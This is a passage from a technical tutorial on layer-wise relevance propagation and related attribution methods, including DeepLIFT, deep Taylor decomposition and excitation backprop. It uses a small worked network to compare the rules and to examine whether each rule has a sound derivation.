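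This argument holds only if the sum is positive. For contributions of 1 and −2 and $\gamma = 1$, the denominator is 2 − 2 = 0. Hidden ReLU neurons with a negative sum don't cause this problem because they are inactive and receive no relevance from these rules, but a class with a negative logit could. Sarpong and Commey list the rule for the upper layers of deep classifiers, whereas Samek and colleagues recommend it in their review for the lower convolutions, where Montavon's code also applies it.

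### The alpha-beta rule and its two notations

The last row of the table has the wrong total, and two features of the alpha-beta rule make it easy to get wrong. One is the notation. Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $z_j^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions, including the bias if it is positive, and $z_j^-$ is the corresponding negative sum. The second fraction is positive because its numerator and denominator are both negative. So $\beta$ has to be negative for an input with a negative contribution to get negative relevance from a neuron with positive relevance. Bach and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$.

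In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues moved the minus sign into the formula:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0$$

The sign convention for $\beta$ changed, so the setting first written as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ was later written as $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, with no change to the calculation. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) uses only one parameter, $\beta$, which sets how much inhibition enters the map.

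Some later papers still use the older notation. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) gives the formula with a plus sign, and *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$. If $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ are taken from a paper that uses a minus sign and put into the plus-sign formula, every neuron with both positive and negative contributions passes on three times its relevance.

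The translation paper also mentions $\alpha = \beta = \tfrac12$, which the newer notation excludes. It describes this setting as treating positive and negative contributions as equally important. They do get equal weight, but both fractions are positive, so an input that pushed a neuron down gets relevance of the same sign as one that pushed it up. The paper's experiments used $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which is the z-plus rule.

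The rule divides the positive and negative contributions by their separate totals, so they don't cancel in a denominator, and no constant absorbs relevance. Bach and colleagues presented it as a way to stabilise the messages without leaking relevance and to control manually how much negative evidence to show. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ in the newer notation, a neuron sends out one unit of negative relevance for every two of positive, which they give as the reason their maps were mostly positive. In 2016, Samek and colleagues described the maps from this setting as sharp and nice-looking.

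The other difficulty is that the rule does not conserve relevance at a neuron with no negative contributions. In the small network, $h_1$ makes the only positive contribution to the output and $h_2$ the only negative one, so $h_1$ receives 2 × 4 = 8 and $h_2$ receives −1 × 4 = −4. These add up to the score of 4. Neuron $h_2$ has one contribution of each sign, so it sends 2 × (−4) = −8 to $x_1$ and −1 × (−4) = 4 to $x_2$, which add up to the −4 it received. But $h_1$ has no negative contributions, so it sends 2 × 8 = 16 to the inputs, twice what it received. It divides this in the ratio 2 to 1, giving 10.67 to $x_1$ and 5.33 to $x_2$. In total, $x_1$ gets 2.67 and $x_2$ gets 9.33, which add up to 12 instead of 4.

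Montavon and colleagues rewrite the rule in a way that shows where the extra 8 comes from. They split the relevance of a neuron into a part $\alpha R_j$, which goes to the inputs that excited it, and a "counter-relevance" $-\beta R_j$, which goes to the inputs that inhibited it. For $h_1$, these are 16 and −8. No input inhibited $h_1$, so no input receives the −8. A small negative bias on $h_1$ would make the formula well defined, but the bias would take the −8 and the inputs would still receive 16.

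Several descriptions of the rule overlook this case. Samek and colleagues wrote that choosing $\alpha - \beta = 1$ enforces conservation from layer to layer. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) writes each rule as a matrix in which each column lists the fractions of its relevance that one neuron passes to its inputs. It claims that all columns add up to the same positive constant under the alpha-beta rule, even if $\alpha - \beta$ is not 1. But in the small network, the column for $h_1$ adds up to 2 and the column for $h_2$ adds up to 1. Both claims hold only if every neuron with relevance to pass on has both positive and negative contributions.

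A hidden neuron with hundreds of active inputs will nearly always meet that condition. Average pooling replaces each small block of activations with their mean, so all its weights are positive and it never meets the condition. After a ReLU, the rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ would double the total relevance at every average-pooling layer, and five of these layers would multiply it by 32.

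For a neuron without negative contributions, the second fraction is 0/0, but a program may not report an error. Montavon's tutorial has no code for the alpha-beta rule, but its code for other rules adds $10^{-9}$ to every denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Doing the same here would turn 0/0 into 0, and $h_1$ would still pass on 16.

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0 for any neuron that lacks negative contributions can restore the total. Then $h_1$ sends 5.33 and 2.67, and the inputs get −2.67 and 6.67, which add up to 4. However, this change also turns $x_1$ from evidence for the class into evidence against it. If a paper reports only "alpha 2, beta 1", readers can't tell which of these two maps its code would produce. A colour scale normalised to the largest value would also hide the difference in totals.

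The alpha-beta rule keeps individual messages within bounds, but the relevance map can still jump. At $x_2 = 1.33$, $h_2$ has an activation of 0.01 and subtracts only 0.02 from the score, but it receives the full −6.64 because it is the only negative contribution. When $x_2$ reaches 1.34, $h_2$ switches off and that relevance vanishes. Under the unrepaired rule, the relevance of $x_1$ then jumps from 2.67 to 16. This happens only when a single input makes up a whole group. If several neurons contribute negatively and the contribution of one falls to zero, the others take over its share.

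### The first layer

The rules so far suit layers whose inputs are ReLU activations, which are never negative. Pixel values, however, can be negative because they are usually normalised before entering the network. Montavon's VGG-16 example does this by subtracting an average colour from each pixel and dividing by a standard deviation. In the red channel, black becomes −2.12, white becomes 2.25, and a medium value of 0.485 on the original scale from 0 to 1 becomes zero. LRP-0 and z-plus assign no relevance to a pixel channel whose normalised value is zero, however strongly the network responds to it.

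Published formulas also differ when inputs are negative. Some split the contributions $a_i w_{ij}$ by sign, and others split only the weights. The two methods agree if no input is negative. But an input of −1 with a weight of −1 contributes +1, which belongs to the positive group under the first method and the negative group under the second.

Three rules avoid these problems, each with a different idea of what an input's share should depend on. The w-squared rule uses only the weights:

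$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j$$

It is meant for inputs that can take any real value. The flat rule does not use the weights either, and gives each of a neuron's $n$ inputs the same share:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{n}\, R_j$$

The box rule, also written z-B, is for inputs with a known range, such as pixels. If input $i$ must lie between $l_i$ and $h_i$ (here a limit, not a hidden neuron), and $w^-$ is the negative part of a weight, then

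$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(a_{i'} w_{i'j} - l_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'j}^-\right)}\, R_j$$

The numerator equals $w_{ij}(a_i - l_i)$ for a positive weight and $w_{ij}(a_i - h_i)$ for a negative weight. In both cases, it measures how much the neuron's sum would fall if that input took the allowed value that makes the sum smallest.

This comparison of the rules in the small network uses LRP-0 for the output layer, which gives $h_1$ a relevance of 6 and $h_2$ a relevance of −2. It assumes that each input ranges from 0 to 3.

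| Rule for the first layer | Sent by h1 to x1, x2 | Sent by h2 to x1, x2 | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, 2 | −8, 6 | −4 | +8 |
| w-squared | 3, 3 | −0.62, −1.38 | +2.38 | +1.62 |
| Flat | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Box, range 0 to 3 | 4, 2 | −0.8, −1.2 | +3.2 | +0.8 |

The box rule gives $x_2$ a negative message from $h_2$, whereas LRP-0 gives it a positive one because $x_2$ lowers $h_2$. The box rule compares each input with the value in its range that would make $h_2$ lowest. For $x_2$, which is 1, that value is 3, and it would lower $h_2$ by another 6. This gives $x_2$ a numerator of 6, compared with 4 for $x_1$. Because $h_2$ has negative relevance, $x_2$ gets the larger negative message. The result also depends on the limits of the range. If the range were 0 to 10, the map would be 3.74 and 0.26, so the limits should be the values that pixels can really take.

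None of the three rules produces a negative fraction, so each neuron's relevance keeps its sign as it propagates to the pixels. A pixel can have negative relevance only if a neuron above it does.

The box rule can also give relevance to an empty background. A pixel at its lower limit gets nothing through positive weights but gets a share through negative ones, because a brighter pixel would have lowered the neuron's sum. Montavon's digit maps, which use this rule, show two horizontal bars of positive relevance next to a handwritten 3, where ink would have made it look like an 8. The map for a 4 marks the gap above it that would be closed in a 9. In a photograph of a castle, the rule gives positive relevance to the castle's outline and negative relevance to a traffic sign and a roof at the left.

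The flat rule would be useless in a network whose first layer is dense, because every pixel would receive the same value, as in the table. In a convolutional layer, each neuron sees only a small patch, so equal shares still show roughly where the relevance lies. Samek and colleagues suggest spreading relevance evenly from some intermediate layer to the input to lower a map's resolution. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* reports using the flat or the w-squared rule, together with the alpha-beta rule, for networks that play Atari video games.

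### Four steps and their cost

LRP-0 and the epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules are special cases of one formula, which Montavon's tutorial uses to implement the first three with the same few lines of code. A function $\rho$ modifies the weights, and $\varepsilon$ may be zero:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\, \rho(w_{ij})}{\varepsilon + \sum_{i'} a_{i'}\, \rho(w_{i'j})}\, R_j$$

LRP-0 and the epsilon rule do not change the weights. The gamma rule uses $\rho(w) = w + \gamma w^+$, and z-plus uses $\rho(w) = w^+$ if the activations are not negative. The sum in the denominator includes the bias, to which $\rho$ is also applied. Unlike Bach and colleagues, the tutorial does not adjust the sign of $\varepsilon$ to match the sum, but this makes no difference for active ReLU neurons, whose sums are positive.

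The calculation for one layer then takes four steps:

1. Run the layer forwards with the modified weights: $z_j = \varepsilon + \sum_i a_i\, \rho(w_{ij})$.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by the result: $s_j = R_j / z_j$.
3. Carry these ratios backwards through the same weights: $c_i = \sum_j \rho(w_{ij})\, s_j$.
4. Multiply by the activations: $R_i = a_i c_i$.

For the lower layer of the small network with $\gamma = 1$, the relevances from the layer above are 4.8 and −0.8. Step 1 gives sums of 6 and 5, and step 2 gives ratios of 0.8 and −0.16. The modified weights from $x_1$ are 2 and 4, and those from $x_2$ are 2 and −3, so step 3 gives 1.6 − 0.64 = 0.96 for $x_1$ and 1.6 + 0.48 = 2.08 for $x_2$. Multiplying these by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives the relevances in the table of rules, 1.92 and 2.08.

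For a dense layer, steps 1 and 3 are each a single matrix multiplication. A convolutional layer is harder to write as a matrix, but step 3 can instead be computed as the gradient of $\sum_j z_j s_j$ with respect to the activations. Deep-learning libraries already compute such gradients for every standard layer. The program must treat $s_j$ as a constant, because $s_j$ depends on the activations through $z_j$, and differentiating that dependence too would give a different result.

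The alpha-beta rule with $\beta$ above zero does not fit the formula, since it divides the positive and negative contributions by separate totals. A program has to run the steps once for each group, then combine the results. The box rule needs three sets of inputs in steps 1 and 3: the actual pixels with the original weights, the lower limits with the positive weights, and the upper limits with the negative weights.

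An explanation takes about three times as long as a single prediction, according to Samek and colleagues. That fits the procedure, since each layer runs once for the prediction, once more with modified weights, and once backwards. They timed LRP on a graphics processor against occlusion, which covered a 32-by-32-pixel patch at a time, and against integrated gradients with 25 evaluations per image:

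| Explanations per second | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 204.1 | 188.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Occlusion | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The differences in speed depend partly on the settings, because occlusion would run faster with larger steps between patches, and integrated gradients would run faster with fewer evaluations. LRP is faster but takes more work to set up, because it needs access to every layer and someone has to choose a rule for each. Occlusion works on any model that returns a score, even one on someone else's server, and integrated gradients needs only the gradient.

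## Can the rules be derived?

When Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition in 2015, they wrote that the choice among LRP's rules had been mainly heuristic and lacked a strong theoretical justification. A rule with a derivation would be easier to defend than one that merely produces good-looking maps. An exact result connects LRP-0 to the gradient. Deep Taylor decomposition offers derivations of z-plus and several other rules, but they depend on an approximation that fails even in the small network.

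### LRP-0 equals gradient times input

Take a network made of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, and use LRP-0 in every layer. The relevance of each neuron then equals its activation times the derivative of the score with respect to that activation:

$$R_j = a_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The proof works down from the output. The output's relevance is $f$, and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1, so the equation holds there. Now suppose that it holds for all neurons $j$ in some layer. A neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

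$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

An active ReLU has $a_j = z_j$, so the fraction $a_j / z_j$ is 1, the same as its slope. An inactive ReLU has $a_j = 0$, so the fraction is 0, which is also its slope. We can therefore replace the fraction with the slope, and by the chain rule the sum becomes the derivative of $f$ with respect to $a_i$. The equation then also holds for neuron $i$.

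A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its inputs, and LRP sends all of the unit's relevance to that input. The derivative of the unit's output is 1 with respect to the largest input and 0 with respect to the others, so the equation also holds here. At the input layer, $a_i$ is the input value $x_i$, and the equation becomes gradient times input.

In the small network, the derivatives of the score with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 2 and −2. Multiplying them by the activations, 3 and 1, gives the relevances 6 and −2. LRP-0 then sends $2/3$ of the 6 to $x_1$. The 3 in the denominator is the activation of $h_1$, which is also a factor of the 6, so it cancels and leaves $2 \times 2 = 4$. The activations cancel in the other messages too, which is why both methods gave −4 and 8.

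Shrikumar and colleagues published a proof in 2016 that chains two layers and cancels the activation between them. They pointed out that computing gradient times input directly involves no division, so it avoids the numerical instability that the epsilon rule was meant to fix. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gives a proof by induction much like the one above. Ancona and colleagues then extended the result to other activation functions by keeping the fraction $a_j / z_j$ in place of the slope.

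### When the equality fails

The fraction equals the slope only where the activation function follows a straight line through the origin. Shrikumar and colleagues stated the result for all piecewise linear functions, which is too broad. For example, a unit that outputs its sum, capped at 1, is piecewise linear, but at a sum of 2 its fraction is ½ and its slope is 0.

The hyperbolic tangent is an S-shaped function that passes through the origin. At a sum of 2, its slope is only 0.07, but the fraction (output divided by sum) is 0.48. The fraction is the average slope between 0 and 2, so LRP-0 still passes relevance through a neuron whose output barely changes with its input. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its sum is zero, so the fraction is very large near zero. At a sum of 0.01, it is about 50, although the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful maps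 for digit classifiers with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU). The relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, and they suspected that these large fractions were the reason.

The epsilon rule matches gradient times input only as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $x_1$ received a relevance of −0.8 instead of −4. The match also requires starting from the logit, because any other starting value multiplies the whole map by a constant.

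The proof also requires $z_j$ to include the bias. Kindermans and colleagues ensure this by treating each bias as an extra neuron, as Arras and colleagues do. In the earlier example, adding a bias of 1 to $h_1$ changes neither the gradient nor the map of −4 and 8. If we left the bias out of the denominator, the inputs would share all 8 units of relevance from $h_1$ and the map would be −2.67 and 8.67. These values add up to the score but no longer equal gradient times input. A map can both conserve the score at the inputs and equal gradient times input only if the shares of the biases cancel.

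### What LRP-0 inherits

Kindermans and colleagues see the equality as support for LRP-0, because for any one input a ReLU network performs the same calculation as some linear function, and LRP-0 gives the exact terms of that function. This is a better justification than conservation alone, which the absurd maps also satisfy.

But the linear function changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, which is why the LRP-0 map jumped when $h_2$ switched off. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which the gradient stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, note that the number of these regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, which makes them tiny. A small change to an image can then move it through many regions.

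In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) show the problem with a single ReLU that has one input $x$ and a bias of −10. Its output is zero until $x$ reaches 10 and then rises smoothly. Just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but gradient times input gives slightly more than 10 to $x$ and −10 to the bias. They saw the same effect in a network trained on simulated DNA to detect two short patterns. The importance of a pattern jumped once its match passed a certain strength and then barely increased for better matches, so some weak matches got far too much importance.

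LRP-0 also uses zero as its point of comparison, because gradient times input estimates the effect of setting an input to zero. Kindermans and colleagues interpret this as an assumption that the data contain no noise and that everything in the input is informative. They tested this on a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons by adding increasing amounts of noise to the images. The LRP-0 maps were crisp without noise, partly because black pixels had a value of zero and could get no relevance, but they deteriorated as the noise increased.

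Structured disturbances can make even a linear model hard to explain. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) uses a toy dataset in which the first input is a signal plus a disturbance and the second input is the disturbance alone. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal perfectly. If the signal is 0.5 and the disturbance is 3, the inputs are 3.5 and 3, and LRP-0 gives them relevances of 3.5 and −3. The −3 correctly describes the calculation, since the model needs $x_2$ to remove the disturbance, but it would mislead someone looking for the signal, because $x_2$ contains none of it.

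### DeepLIFT and the choice of a reference

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed DeepLIFT as a way around both the jumps and the fixed zero. The user picks a reference input and runs it through the network, and DeepLIFT divides the difference between the two scores among the inputs. For weighted sums, it multiplies each input's change by its weight. For an activation function, its Rescale rule replaces the slope with the ratio of the two changes, where the superscript 0 marks values at the reference:

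$$m_j = \frac{a_j - a_j^0}{z_j - z_j^0}$$

For the neuron with a bias of −10 and a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives $x$ exactly the neuron's output, which grows smoothly from zero. In the tiny network from 2016, where gradient times input gave both inputs zero, DeepLIFT gives them −0.13 and −0.27, which add up to the drop of 0.4 in the output.

If all biases are zero and the reference is zero, every reference activation in a ReLU network is also zero. The ratio is then $a_j / z_j$, and DeepLIFT gives the same map as LRP-0, as Ancona and colleagues prove. Other references can give very different maps. In the small network, for example, the reference $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ has a score of 2. As $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2, the sum going into $h_2$ rises from −3 to 1, but its activation rises only from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ¼. The change in $x_1$ adds 4 to the score through $h_1$ and subtracts $4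 \times \tfrac14 \times 2 = 2$ through $h_2$. So $x_1$ gets +2, and $x_2$, which did not change, gets 0.

| Method | Reference (x1, x2) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0), implied | −4 | +8 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0, 0) | −4 | +8 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (0, 1) | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | (0, 0) | −1 | +5 | 4 |

The last row uses DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative changes at a neuron separately. It measures each group's effect before and after adding the other group, then averages the two results. At $h_2$, the positive change of 4 raises the activation by 4 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so it gets 2.5. The negative change gets −1.5. The resulting map of −1 and 5 matches the Shapley values exactly because each group at $h_2$ contains only one input. In larger networks, RevealCancel only approximates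 the Shapley values.

No formula determines the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against. They used black for handwritten digits and the average frequency of each letter for DNA. In a 2017 test, they erased up to 20% of a digit's pixels to make a classifier mistake it for another digit. RevealCancel picked more effective pixels than the other backward methods. But integrated gradients, which also avoids the jumps, did about as well as gradient times input, so the researchers concluded that jumps and saturated neurons are not common problems in digit images.

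### Deep Taylor decomposition of one neuron

The proof for LRP-0 gives no reason to use z-plus or the box rule. Montavon and colleagues looked for one in the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function using its value and slopes at a nearby point. They take a root point $\tilde{x}$, where the function is zero, and define the relevance of each pixel $p$ as its term in

$$f(x) \approx \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p)$$

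Ideally, the root point would be the same picture with only the object blurred away. Finding such a point for a whole network takes a slow search that may fail. In experiments on digits, expanding around the nearest root also lost a large part of the relevance. The expansion was therefore done one neuron at a time.

Consider a neuron whose relevance equals its activation, $R_j = \max(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j)$, and whose bias is not positive. Starting from the actual inputs, we move along some direction $v$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero:

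$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i - t\,v_i, \qquad t = \frac{z_j}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}$$

The slope for input $i$ is $w_{ij}$, so its term is $w_{ij}(a_i - \tilde{a}_i)$. Substituting the root gives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

This expansion is exact, because the neuron is linear all the way to the root. The direction alone determines the rule. For $h_2$, with weights 2 and −3 and an activation of 1, the common rules correspond to these choices:

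| Rule | Direction v | Root point (x1, x2) | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | +4 | −3 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| w-squared | (2, −3) | (1.85, 1.23) | +0.31 | +0.69 |
| z-plus | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| Box, range 0 to 3 | (2, −2) | (1.8, 1.2) | +0.4 | +0.6 |

LRP-0 moves the input straight towards zero. The w-squared rule moves it along the weights to the nearest root. The z-plus rule reduces only the inputs with positive weights, so $x_2$ stays at 1 and gets no relevance. The box rule moves the input towards the corner of the permitted range where the neuron's sum is lowest. The gamma rule came later, and Sixt and Landgraf list the direction that produces it.

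Montavon and colleagues choose among the directions based on which input values are possible. If inputs can be any real number, they use the nearest root. For ReLU activations, which can't be negative, they use the z-plus rule, whose root has no negative values. For pixels, they use the box rule, which keeps the root inside the permitted range.

But more than one rule has a root among the permitted inputs. The root at zero is also allowed for ReLU activations, and the supplement to their paper derives LRP-0 from it. LRP-0 fails only their separate requirement that relevance never be negative. Even with that requirement, many choices remain. If the weights are not zero, setting $v_i = q_i / w_{ij}$ gives each input any share $q_i$ we like, as long as the shares add up to one. Splitting the relevance of $h_2$ equally between its two inputs corresponds to a root at (1.75, 1.17), which has no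 negative values and is closer to the actual inputs than the root for z-plus. The flat rule therefore has as good a Taylor derivation here as z-plus does.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed taking the direction from data instead, by estimating how a neuron's inputs vary with the signal it detects. According to Sixt and Landgraf, *Learning how to explain neural networks* developed this into a method that learns root points. In the paper's toy dataset, the signal changes only $x_1$, so the direction is (1, 0) and the root for the input (3.5, 3) is (3, 3). All 0.5 units of relevance therefore go to $x_1$. The method gives a reason for the choice of root, but it needs training data and locates the signal instead of describing how the model computed its output.

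### From one neuron to a deep network

The derivation so far assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation. That is true for a single layer of ReLUs whose activations are simply added up, and for such networks Montavon and colleagues prove that z-plus, w-squared and the box rule give maps that conserve the score and have no negative values. In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden neuron also depends on the layers above it. If those layers use z-plus, it has the form

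$$R_j = a_j\, c_j$$

where $c_j$ collects everything that comes from above. Montavon and colleagues argue that $c_j$ depends only weakly on the activations, and they treat it as a positive constant. It then multiplies all of the neuron's weights and its bias by the same number and cancels in the formula for the shares, so the rules for one layer carry over unchanged.

In the small network, treating $c$ as constant gives a badly wrong result. Under z-plus, $h_1$ has an activation of 3 and receives the entire score of 4, so $c$ is 4/3. Lowering $x_1$ from 2 to 1.5 reduces the activation to 2.5, and a constant $c$ would reduce the relevance to 3.33. But the score rises to 5 and $h_1$ still receives all of it, so its relevance rises to 5 and $c$ rises to 2.

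Near the present inputs, the relevance of $h_1$ equals the score, $-2x_1 + 8x_2$. Treating $c$ as constant replaces this formula with $\tfrac43(x_1 + x_2)$. Both formulas give 4 at the present inputs. Expanding the correct formula around zero assigns −4 to $x_1$ and 8 to $x_2$, which is gradient times input. Expanding the approximate one around zero assigns them 2.67 and 1.33, which is the z-plus map. The approximation alone changes $x_1$ from evidence against the class to the strongest evidence for it.

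In a large network, a single neuron has less influence on the layers above, so $c$ may vary less, but Montavon and colleagues give no bound on the error. They also tried replacing the assumption of a constant $c$ with small models trained to predict the upper neurons' relevance from the activations below. On a digit classifier with two hidden stages, the resulting maps looked about as good as those with a constant $c$. The learned version conserves relevance only as well as these models fit, and each network being explained needs its own set of models.

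### Sixt and Landgraf's objections

Some researchers have cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview that calls LRP trustworthy because of its "theoretical underpinning", and they check whether the theory supports that claim.

They prove that going layer by layer does not give more freedom to place the roots, although Montavon and colleagues had hoped that roots would be easier to find for small pieces of the network. A first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within one linear region, and the valid roots for each layer's relevance must still lie within one linear region of the network above that layer. Requiring biases to be zero or negative doesn't help much either. It ensures that the output is zero when all inputs are zero, but if every bias is −1, all neurons are off at that point. The gradient there is zero, so the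 point lies in a different region from any input with a positive score.

Another theorem covers roots that stay fixed when the input changes slightly. Carrying out the full expansion through all the layers then gives

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. With a root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input, the noisy map that the method was supposed to improve on. If the roots do change with the input, the formula also contains their derivatives, which the theory leaves open. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation. Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the boundaries between regions, but each additional layer would then bring in derivatives of a higher order.

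They also tested whether the roots used in practice are valid. Their network had three layers of ten ReLU neurons, with random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradients at the input and at the roots, which must be equal if both points lie in the same region. None of the four rules met this condition for every root. For the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the root could not explain that output.

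Sixt and Landgraf wanted only to prove that these rules do not guarantee valid roots, and one counterexample is enough for that. The network was tiny and untrained, so the percentages may be quite different for a real classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have more regions. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for a valid root, so the share of valid roots could be lower than 38.7%.

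The objection undermines the derivation more than the rules. The z-plus rule still conserves relevance, keeps it positive and limits the size of each message, and none of this requires a Taylor expansion. The root points still help describe what a rule compares a neuron with. But they can't show that z-plus is the correct rule for a deep network, because other roots would support other rules equally well. Shapley values have a stronger justification, since they are the only division that satisfies a particular set of four axioms. Sixt and Landgraf know of no comparable result for deep Taylor decomposition.

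A rule that has a derivation can still have other defects. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that most modified backward methods, including LRP and deep Taylor decomposition but not DeepLIFT, produce maps that don't depend on the parameters of the later layers. This can't apply to LRP-0, because its map contains the full gradient.

In a 2015 comparison, Montavon and colleagues found their derived rules better than the older LRP rules in some respects and worse in others. Deep Taylor maps varied less from one network to another, while the older rules needed different parameters for each. But the LRP maps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and they left explaining why to future work. By 2019, as Sixt and Landgraf point out, the overview of LRP was recommending a mixture of LRP-0, epsilon and gamma rules, and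 advising users to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best.

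## Excitation backprop: relevance as the probability of being selected

The z-plus rule can also be justified without a Taylor expansion. Zhang and colleagues arrived at the same calculation from a model of visual attention in which neurons compete, and each new winner comes from among the neurons that excited the previous winner.

### From a fixed winner to a random one

The model of attention is Selective Tuning, which Tsotsos, Culhane and colleagues (1995) presented in *Modeling visual attention via selective tuning*. Tsotsos (2005) describes the model's winner-take-all competition as narrowing from coarse to fine, selecting regions instead of single points, and inhibiting whatever surrounds the attended item.

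In a simplified version with one winner per layer, $h_1$ wins the hidden layer of the small network because only $h_1$ raises the output. It receives 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so $x_1$ wins the input layer. The map is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and it would be the same if $x_1$ had contributed only 1.01. Zhang and colleagues wanted to compare the maps for two classes, which may differ only slightly, so they needed the finer gradations that random selection gives. *STNet* (2017) applied Selective Tuning itself to convolutional networks, also to locate objects.

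If neuron $j$ has won, the probability that its input $i$ wins next is

$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\, w_{i'j}^+}$$

This is the conditional winning probability. Zhang and colleagues interpret the weight as the expected feature and the activation as how strongly that feature is present. An input is likely to win only if both are large. Inputs with negative weights can only reduce $j$'s activation, so they can't win.

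The formula rests on two assumptions about neurons. The first is that no activation is negative, which is true after a ReLU and keeps the fractions between 0 and 1. The second is that each neuron detects some visual feature and its activation increases with the confidence of the detection. Zhang and colleagues support this with studies that found detectors for edges and colours in low layers and for objects and body parts in higher ones. The fractions can be computed without the second assumption, but their interpretation depends on it. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its activation may be high even though the feature relevant to $j$ is absent.

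Some activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, can produce negative values but have a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues suggest shifting these activations to make them non-negative. Their formula adds the lower bound, but it should be subtracted. For the hyperbolic tangent, the bound is −1, so subtracting it turns an activation of −1 into 0 and an activation of 0 into 1. A neuron whose original activation is 0 can therefore be selected.

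### A random walk from the class to the image

A neuron can win through any of the neurons it feeds into. Its marginal winning probability (MWP) adds up these possibilities:

$$P(i) = \sum_j P(i \mid j)\, P(j)$$

The recursion starts from a probability distribution over the output neurons, usually with all the probability on one class. In the small network, the output has a probability of 1. Its only excitatory connection comes from $h_1$, so $h_1$ also gets 1 and $h_2$ gets 0. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ contribute 2 and 1 to $h_1$, so they get $2/3$ and $1/3$.

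We can picture this as a walker who starts at the output and steps down to a random input at each layer. Out of 3,000 walks, about 2,000 would end at $x_1$ and 1,000 at $x_2$. The walk is an absorbing Markov chain. It is a Markov chain because the probability of the next step depends only on the present position, and it is absorbing because every walk eventually reaches a neuron in the bottom layer, which it can't leave.

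Let $Q$ contain the probabilities of stepping between neurons above the bottom layer. The expected numbers of visits to these neurons are the entries of

$$N = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} Q^k = (I - Q)^{-1}$$

In the small network, $Q$ has one nonzero entry, the 1 for the step from the output to $h_1$. A walk that starts at the output therefore visits the output once, $h_1$ once and $h_2$ never. Multiplying these visit counts by the probabilities of stepping from each neuron to the inputs gives $2/3$ and $1/3$ again. A walk in a feedforward network cannot return to a neuron it has left, so the expected number of visits to a neuron equals the probability of visiting it.

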